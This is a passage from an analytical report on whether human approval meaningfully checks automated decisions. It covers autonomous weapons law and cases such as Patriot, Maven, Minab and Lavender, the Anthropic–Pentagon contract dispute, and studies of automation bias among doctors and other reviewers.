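Defensive weapons are exempt because operators may not have time to approve each interception. A low-flying anti-ship missile may come over the horizon about 25 kilometres from its target. At 300 metres a second, it arrives in 83 seconds. If an operator must approve each interception and needs 20 seconds to assess each missile, they can deal with only four in that time, so an attacker who fires ten at once will get some through.

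### Patriot: what supervision missed in 2003

Supervised defensive weapons can also kill the wrong people. Patriot, an American air-defence system, can engage targets automatically or wait for an operator's order. It shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, nine years before the Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons.

On the night of 22 March, Patriot's software classified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet's identification signal did not get through, and the Patriot crew lacked the communications equipment to get a wider picture of the air traffic. They had very little time and believed a missile was coming for them, so they fired, killing both airmen.

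On 2 April another Patriot unit detected what looked like a ballistic missile, but the track was false. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander ordered the launchers made ready while the system was in automatic mode, and it fired without a separate order. The missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The operators formally had a chance to object, but they do not seem to have realised that making the launchers ready would allow the system to fire.

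The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties while Iraq launched only nine ballistic missiles at Patriot-defended areas. Under these conditions, even a system that recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile would raise about 13 alarms, four of them false. A crew that knew this would have had good reason to hesitate, but the army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the software. The board recommended more operator involvement and control. The crew's trust in the software is an example of automation bias, which researchers have also measured in experiments.

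### What Congress might add

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that would write much of the Pentagon's policy into law. The contents list of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) includes one section on policy for autonomous weapons and another on "human oversight of use of force".

According to Liang, the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds some detail. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene in an attack or end it, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. They would also have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind their selection of targets. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

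As Liang describes them, these duties do not require approval before each attack. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which does not cover military systems, is similar in this respect. In the drone example, an operator could call off the dive if the radio link worked. If it didn't, much would depend on what counts as fail-safe, because the drone could follow a predictable procedure either by flying home or by completing its attack.

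The records could make a bigger difference. If investigators know that the drone identified the allied radar from a single three-second signal, they can recommend a stricter threshold. Without the records, they may learn only that the drone hit the wrong vehicle. But the draft assigns the Pentagon's operational testing office to check whether weapons work under realistic conditions, and Liang reports that the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

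The draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the draft would also create a new command for drones. Putting the review process into law would mainly prevent the Pentagon from dropping it on its own. That possibility became more pressing on 5 June 2026, when President Trump signed a memorandum directing the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09.

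The House bill gave the Pentagon more discretion. Its section on the subject, which the House Armed Services Committee calls an "update of policy", requires the department to revise its directive while considering many of the same issues. The bill may reach further in one respect, because Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that House lawmakers wanted to extend limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so it doesn't apply to a program that only compiles a list of targets.

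The Senate never passed its committee's bill. A motion to begin considering it needed 60 votes and failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the two bills.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) promotes autonomy in places, with sections on "operational autonomy" for uncrewed ships and on autonomous defences against small drones. The Senate committee's oversight rules will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs. The House offered a looser alternative, so anyone relying on the Senate's wording would need to check it against the enacted law. In October the Center for American Progress'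 *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) had urged Congress to include robust safeguards.

### The UN agrees to draft rules

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 they agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, but the governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

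The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement on autonomous weapons, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. India and Israel have argued in earlier rounds that the existing laws of war are sufficient or that a treaty would be premature. Austria, Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan and many other states want a treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 for further consultations, with only Belarus, North Korea and Russia against, but many of the states in favour have not committed to a treaty. The Geneva talks also work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

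The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed one of the more specific sets of rules. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects the user cannot adequately understand or predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and require supervision by a human who can intervene in time. Under these rules, the drone in the example might be lawful if its square were small and empty of civilians, but not if it searched a city for a week.

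China has supported a ban in principle, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. Its proposal describes "unacceptable" systems as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to evolve by themselves beyond human expectations. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five properties, so banning that class might change little.

Opponents of a treaty also argue that compliance would be hard to verify. An inspector can count missile silos, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. A state could demonstrate a drone that requires human approval to attack, then install an update that removes the requirement just before a war. Supporters can reply that the laws of war already contain many rules that inspectors can't verify in advance, and that a clear rule still influences what manufacturers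 build and what soldiers will agree to do.

### Nuclear launch: an easier agreement

Governments that disagree about autonomous drones have found it easier to take similar positions on nuclear weapons. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had jointly made a similar commitment in 2022.

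None of these is a strong legal barrier. The 2025 act states a policy but sets no penalty, and the Biden–Xi statement has no means of verification. The Senate committee's 2027 draft would go further by categorically banning the use of autonomous systems or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023.

Agreement on banning automated nuclear launch is easier than agreement on autonomous weapons, partly because a launch ban would require few changes. Nuclear states already leave the decision to a leader or a very small group, whereas armies may make thousands of targeting decisions in a day. Automating a launch would also bring little military benefit, because a country with missiles on submarines can retaliate hours after an attack and doesn't need to launch within seconds. In drone warfare, however, a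 state that insists on human approval may lose battles to one that doesn't.

If no authorised person acts, no nuclear missile is launched. This default suits both sides, and each government would like its rivals to have it too. The Soviet Union built a partial exception called Perimeter. If the system detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it could pass the authority to launch to officers in a bunker. By most accounts, those officers still had to act before any missiles were launched.

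A person who controls a nuclear launch may still be relying on a machine's mistaken warning. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov had no power to launch a strike himself, but his report might have influenced the decision.

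A president who receives such a warning may have less than ten minutes to decide, since a long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive and the warning and briefing take up much of that time. The proposed ban would apply to the decision to launch, but AI could still help produce the warning or choose the targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill in June 2026 that would ban using AI to target nuclear weapons. The committee did not include that ban in its draft.

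### How a recommended target reaches a commander

The third kind of decision involves the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the US military. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and helps staff identify targets and pass them on for attack. It doesn't fire weapons, so it falls outside the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

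Suppose it identifies a warehouse as a possible missile store. In simplified form, the decision chain looks like this:

1. Satellites and other sensors collect data, which the system combines with older records. A record may describe the warehouse as it was eight years ago.
2. The software recognises objects, such as lorries of a military type, and recommends the warehouse as a target.
3. Analysts check what the building is and whether it is on a list of protected sites, such as hospitals and schools.
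4. Planners choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. A military lawyer may advise on whether the strike is lawful.
5. A commander with the necessary authority approves the strike, and a crew carries it out.
6. Analysts look at new images to see what the weapon hit.

The commander's approval is a real check, but the commander has probably never seen the warehouse and relies on the information on screen from the earlier steps. If an analyst in step 3 checks the software's recommendation against the same old record the software used, the commander will see what look like two separate confirmations, although both come from one source. The overfilled tank had the same problem because its alarm used the stuck gauge.

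Maven also changes how many targeting decisions people can make. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that an American army corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. The corps estimated that about 20 people using the system could do as much as a targeting cell of some 2,000 people did during the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That is enough time to dismiss an obviously wrong target, but finding out what a building is used for today could take hours.

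### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A Bloomberg investigation counted at least 123 children killed, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), which adds that totals in other reports range from 150 to 175.

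Press analyses of satellite images found that the school building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that a wall had separated the two for years before the strike. Someone relying on an old image could therefore have mistaken the school for part of the base.

Most of what is publicly known about the causes comes from officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, who spoke to Bloomberg. They said investigators found flawed intelligence and outdated satellite imagery. The investigators also found that overreliance on AI and staffing cuts, including in the office that works to protect civilians, had contributed. Staff had used an AI targeting system for work that once took human analysts hours. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

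Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", overstates this evidence. The software may have recommended the site, but the old imagery would have misled a human analyst too, and a better-staffed office might have noticed the school. The AI may have contributed mainly by letting people skip the slow work during which someone could have found a recent image. EconoTimes reported in late October that AI's exact role was still unresolved.

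Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said during the war that humans always make the final decision about what to shoot. David Petraeus, a retired general who once held the same post, said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision in the Minab strike, but he was not reporting a finding of the inquiry.

If he is right, the approval requirement worked as written and the missiles still hit a school. The approving officer could have caught the error only with a reason to doubt what the building was, and the information they received may not have given them one. A more useful rule would require, say, an image from the past month and a separate check of the building's current use before anyone could approve a planned strike on it. This would slow planning for the first day of a campaign, but planners usually have weeks to prepare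 for it.

The official response has been slow. President Trump publicly blamed Iran before the investigation ended. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026) cites officials involved in the inquiry as saying that American officials knew within hours that their own forces were responsible. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, so its account calls for some caution, though it resembles Bloomberg's on the main findings.

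The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN found that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October. The UN mission reported grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

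Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That could help if the software searches for recent images and flags buildings with old records. The Senate committee's bill would also require the Pentagon to report on its progress in reducing harm to civilians.

### Lavender: a dispute about twenty seconds

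The unanswered questions about Minab mostly concern one target, while a dispute over Israel's war in Gaza concerns tens of thousands of targets. In April 2024 the Israeli–Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site *Local Call* published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into a system called Lavender. Abraham's sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

The sources said that the Lavender system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male, even though an internal check of a sample had found that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. They also said that the army had accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one junior militant.

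The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and check that an attack would be lawful.

The two accounts conflict on what the system did, but some of the disagreement may arise because the army cites its rules while the officers describe what they and their colleagues did under pressure. Even if the rules require an independent examination, an officer can complete it in 20 seconds. At that pace, one person could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and checking that they were male would exclude very few of them.

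Outsiders cannot tell from the public evidence whether the 20-second checks were typical. The officers' accounts agree on important details, but they are anonymous, and the army has not released records of how long its analysts spent on each target. Such records would answer the question, which is a good argument for requiring armed forces to keep them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon: a limit set by contract

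An AI provider can also try to limit military uses through its contract. In July 2025 Anthropic, developer of the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

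In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

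Amodei argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. A provider may know more than its customer about how the model fails. The phrase "any lawful use" also sets a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 permits them after review and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive.

The Pentagon holds that the law and the government should decide how the military fights, and that a private company shouldn't add its own restrictions. In court, the government argued that Anthropic might alter or disable its model during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's limits. Anthropic replied that it had no such access once the model was running on the military's classified systems. The government's concern would be reasonable for a system that a supplier could switch off remotely, because people could die if air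 defences stopped working when a company disagreed with the mission.

Unlike the other vetoes in this section, Anthropic's terms exclude whole kinds of use and give nobody the power to refuse a particular strike. The contract's ban on autonomous warfare still allowed a Pentagon analyst to use Claude to help prepare a list of targets for a person to approve. If the Pentagon broke the terms on a classified network, Anthropic might not find out. A contract's strength also depends on the provider's bargaining position, since the customer can turn to a competitor with looser terms.

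The company sued in two courts because the department had used two legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude in its systems posed the kind of national security risk the law covers. The ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the department.

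Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If the ruling stands, another provider that wants to keep its model out of autonomous weapons will have to weigh the risk that the Pentagon will exclude it too. Congress could remove that risk by writing the limit into law for every supplier.

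## How often human reviewers catch machine errors

A rule that a person must approve a strike or an insurance refusal prevents mistakes only if that person notices them. Researchers usually test this by giving professionals cases with known answers, together with machine advice that is sometimes wrong. The advice is often wrong in a third or even half of the cases, because a realistic error rate would produce too few errors to measure how often people catch them. The participants also know that no patient will suffer. The catch rates are therefore only a rough guide to how often reviewers notice errors in a hospital or a command post.

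### Doctors advised by language models

A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as a machine hasn't necessarily copied it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant analysed every conversation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only about half, chosen at random. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't. On these figures, about 70% of the matching errors would have happened anyway. The difference could be due to chance, and at least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

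In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology each answer 16 questions alone. The physicians then saw answers from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

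In 48 decisions, a physician had the right answer and CORA then offered a wrong one. The physician kept the right answer in 31 (about 65%). Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of CORA's citations supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The physicians judged the citations themselves, so this difference doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds. Some may have already doubted their own answer and so been more willing to see a citation as support for CORA's.

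The 65% also leaves out the decisions in which the physician was wrong from the start. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions and that the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those, a catch rate of about 34%. In 44 of the 92, the physician also began with a wrong answer, and none of the physicians found the right one.

How the machine presents its answer can also affect how often reviewers catch its errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and three saw advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, each in a different format. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw only that diagnosis gave the same one in 25% to 31% of cases, and those who saw step-by-step reasoning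 did so in 30%. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gave the top one in 63% to 80% of cases where it was wrong. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists don't consider other diagnoses. But the model was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so a few unusual cases could account for much of the difference.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for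 diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

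Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which some specialists had help from a chatbot called PreA. The researchers could not tell these specialists' notes from those of colleagues without it, which they take as evidence against direct copying. The comparison would probably have revealed wholesale copying, but it looked for general differences in the notes and did not count how often specialists accepted a wrong statement.

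### Radiologists and the cancers AI misses

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study in which ten readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, readers detected a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter gaze pauses on these images.

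When the AI marked harmless tissue, the readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases, compared with 21% when they read them without AI. A mark shows readers where to look and what to reject, whereas they have no reason to look again when the AI misses a tumour. The rate at which reviewers catch false marks may therefore be a poor guide to how often they catch missed tumours, and vice versa.

False alarms from AI can mislead inexperienced reviewers. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested nine radiologists on 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one false AI finding. Without AI, the three least experienced radiologists were certain that nothing was there in 19 of 30 ratings of the false findings. With AI, they were certain in only 7 of 30, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. The three most experienced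 radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without AI.

Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, so a reviewer can notice an error and still let it through.

### The older studies

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports what is probably the best-known experiment of this kind. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

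| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures to practice because the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and made 30% of them wrong.

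Wang and colleagues (2023) used a real AI system that detects a torn ligament in the knee. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each read 200 MRI scans with and without the AI, at least two weeks apart. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% without it to 96.4% with it. The researchers attributed 132 (45.5%) of the 290 errors they made with it to automation bias, because the clinician had diagnosed the scan correctly alone and then incorrectly when shown the AI's wrong diagnosis. In interviews, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

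Bauer cites the 45.5% as an example of oversight failing in the way Article 14 of the EU's AI Act anticipates. The figure sounds worse than it is because the AI also corrected 833 wrong diagnoses. That left few errors of any kind, so the ones the AI had caused made up a large share.

*Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease, cites an old study of real patients in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. About 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. A 75% catch rate is fairly good compared with the experiments, but the patients who were given blood thinners unnecessarily risked serious bleeding.

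### Does the reviewer improve on the machine?

A reviewer who catches some errors may also reject correct answers. The counts from the knee and dermatology studies are detailed enough to estimate how often each happens. In this table, catching an error means ending up with the right answer.

| | Knee scans (2023) | Dermatology questions (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's error rate | 9.1% | 12.5% |
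| Catch rate | 67% | 34% |
| Wrongful veto rate | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| Errors per 1,000, doctors alone | 128 | 292 |
| Errors per 1,000, machine alone | 91 | 125 |
| Errors per 1,000, both together | 36 | 174 |

In the knee study, the clinicians removed far more errors than they added, but in the dermatology study, the physicians would have done better to accept all of CORA's answers. This is probably because the knee clinicians were nearly as accurate as their machine to begin with, and the specialists among them were more accurate, whereas the dermatology physicians were much less accurate than CORA.

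*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination usually did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

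In one of their examples, sorting photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. In another, spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. People who know birds can probably tell when the AI's answer is absurd, but people who can barely recognise a fake review have little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

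Results were better when the task was to create something, such as a text, than when it was to choose between options, as most vetoes require. Nearly all of the experiments predate today's models, and as AI improves, it will outperform the reviewer in more tasks.

Recent medical trials mostly fit this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians improved whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

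*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) asked 101 American physicians to write treatment plans for difficult cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the physicians still scored below the leading models. They often left out the model's good recommendations. Adding all of its recommendations to their own would have produced plans that outscored both the physicians' and the model's, so each evidently included good recommendations that the other had missed.

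These studies don't settle whether to remove the reviewer, because they mostly count every error as equally harmful. *First, do NOHARM* weights errors by severity, and physicians with AI still did worse than the leading models.

### Evidence from defence and engineering

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty, participants' self-confidence and whether the AI was described as highly tested also affected the results.

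The survey doesn't establish that a short introduction to AI would make sceptical military recruits overconfident, because it compared people who already differed in their knowledge and did not train anyone. Its participants were also members of the public, and no lives were at stake. It is better evidence about who trusts AI than about how often a Patriot crew or a targeting officer would catch a mistake.

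The experimental evidence for engineering is thin and mostly old. In a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students with an automated aid responded to about 59% of the events that the aid failed to report. Students without the aid, who watched the gauges themselves, responded to 97%. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated process-control system with software that diagnosed faults. Many did not fully check its diagnoses, and those who checked least were the most likely to follow a false one.

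Neither experiment involved licensed engineers reviewing a design produced by an AI system, so there is little basis for estimating how many errors an engineer's seal prevents. Chemical companies assume that operators respond successfully to an alarm 90% of the time, which is higher than most of the catch rates above. However, closing a valve when a clear alarm sounds is much easier than noticing that a plausible diagnosis is wrong.

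### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers miss machine errors partly because the errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images for an object missed it 7% of the time when half of the images contained it, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. If a machine errs once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer handles 50 a day, an error turns up about once every four working weeks. Bauer argues that the ability to override a system decays precisely when the system is good. Most experiments include errors far more often than once in 1,000 cases, so real catch rates may be lower than the published ones, although real stakes could raise them.

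Reviewers also have limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an influential 2010 analysis by Parasuraman and Manzey that treats automation bias as a problem of how people divide their attention. Someone with other work to do will put less effort into checking a machine that is usually right, which is sensible most of the time.

Direct evidence on the effect of time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In about 7% of cases, wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct initial estimate. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. These experts had looked at the tissue images, whereas a doctor with a quota of 15 insurance files an hour may not have time to examine the evidence in each file.

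People also tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Software can strengthen this effect by filling in the answer in advance. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading* describes a 2025 study in which the form already contained the AI's arthritis grades, so accepting them was easiest. Automation bias appeared in about a third of the inaccurate grades that followed a wrong suggestion.

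Reviewers who use the same information as the machine are likely to make the same mistakes, as with the stuck gauge and the old record of the school in Minab. The Spanish family doctors matched the AI's wrong diagnosis in 38.8% of cases even though it was hidden from them, presumably because the same symptoms misled both. A blood test would have helped them more than another explanation of the conversation.

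### Loss of skill

A reviewer needs to be able to do the task without the machine, and this ability can fade with disuse. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

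This is a large drop for experienced doctors over a short time. They may have grown used to waiting for the software to highlight something. But the study was observational, and the researchers may not have fully accounted for changes in the centres' patients or workload. It also measured only detection without AI, so the same doctors may have found more adenomas overall once they had the software.

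If the effect is real, an approval requirement that works in its first year could work much worse in its fifth, even with the same staff and rules. Hospitals could test for this by having doctors do some examinations without AI and comparing their results over time.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Perhaps the most common recommendation is that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study of six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms, in which researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When radiologists saw the altered rating first, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they rated the image first, they still changed a correct rating to match the wrong one in 33.9%.

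The dermatology physicians also answered first, and they gave up 17 of 48 right answers. An earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, with 199 people in 2021, was more encouraging. Making participants think before they saw the AI's answer, or wait for it, reduced overreliance more than explanations did, though participants liked these designs less. Even if a first judgement doesn't improve the decision, it records what the reviewer thought before seeing the machine's output, which can help to show when a reviewer is approving outputs without checking them.

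In the study of six radiologists, both kinds of error fell by roughly half, to 17.8% and 17.2%, when heatmaps showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI. All six used the heatmaps in their last session, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, deliberately biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy from 73% to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

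Jabbour's explanations were also heatmaps, but the participants were hospital generalists. A breast radiologist can see when a heatmap highlights the wrong tissue, but a generalist may not know which part of an X-ray matters. Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as CORA's citations may have done.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians received six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. To show how reliable ChatGPT might be, the trial also gave half of the physicians its overall accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, coloured by the average rating from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. This is one of the better results for any remedy,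 although the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The light could also turn green for a wrong answer if the other models tend to make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

Warnings alone may not be enough for reviewers to catch machine errors. The knee software displayed its confidence, and the researchers told clinicians beforehand not to trust low-confidence diagnoses. The clinicians still made more mistakes on the scans where the software's confidence was low.

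Wang and colleagues proposed hiding the AI's diagnosis whenever it was more likely to mislead than to help, which would have affected 16 of the 200 scans. They estimated that this would prevent 41.7% of the misleading events but lose just 3.2% of the corrections. Total errors would fall by only 8.6%, because clinicians also make mistakes without AI. The researchers calculated these figures without running a new test. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* explores a similar idea, in which a second model selects the predictions to hide, but it used simulated clinicians.

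The Pakistani physicians were still susceptible to wrong advice after their 20-hour course, though the trial had no untrained group to show whether the course helped. Practice with failures looks more promising. In the process-control experiment, participants who had met false diagnoses during training checked the software more carefully afterwards. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, reviews flight-simulator experiments in which telling people about automation bias and urging them to verify the system improved their performance. Making them responsible for overall performance or accuracy also reduced the bias. Two-person crews were as prone to it as individuals, which raises some doubt about rules that require two people to confirm a match.

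Wu and colleagues had AI models review each other's recommendations. Teams of models from different companies did better than models reviewing their own work, probably because their mistakes differed. The gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. This kind of review could catch errors that tired people miss, but it doesn't give anyone a hearing or add a person answerable for the result.

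### Ben Green's objection

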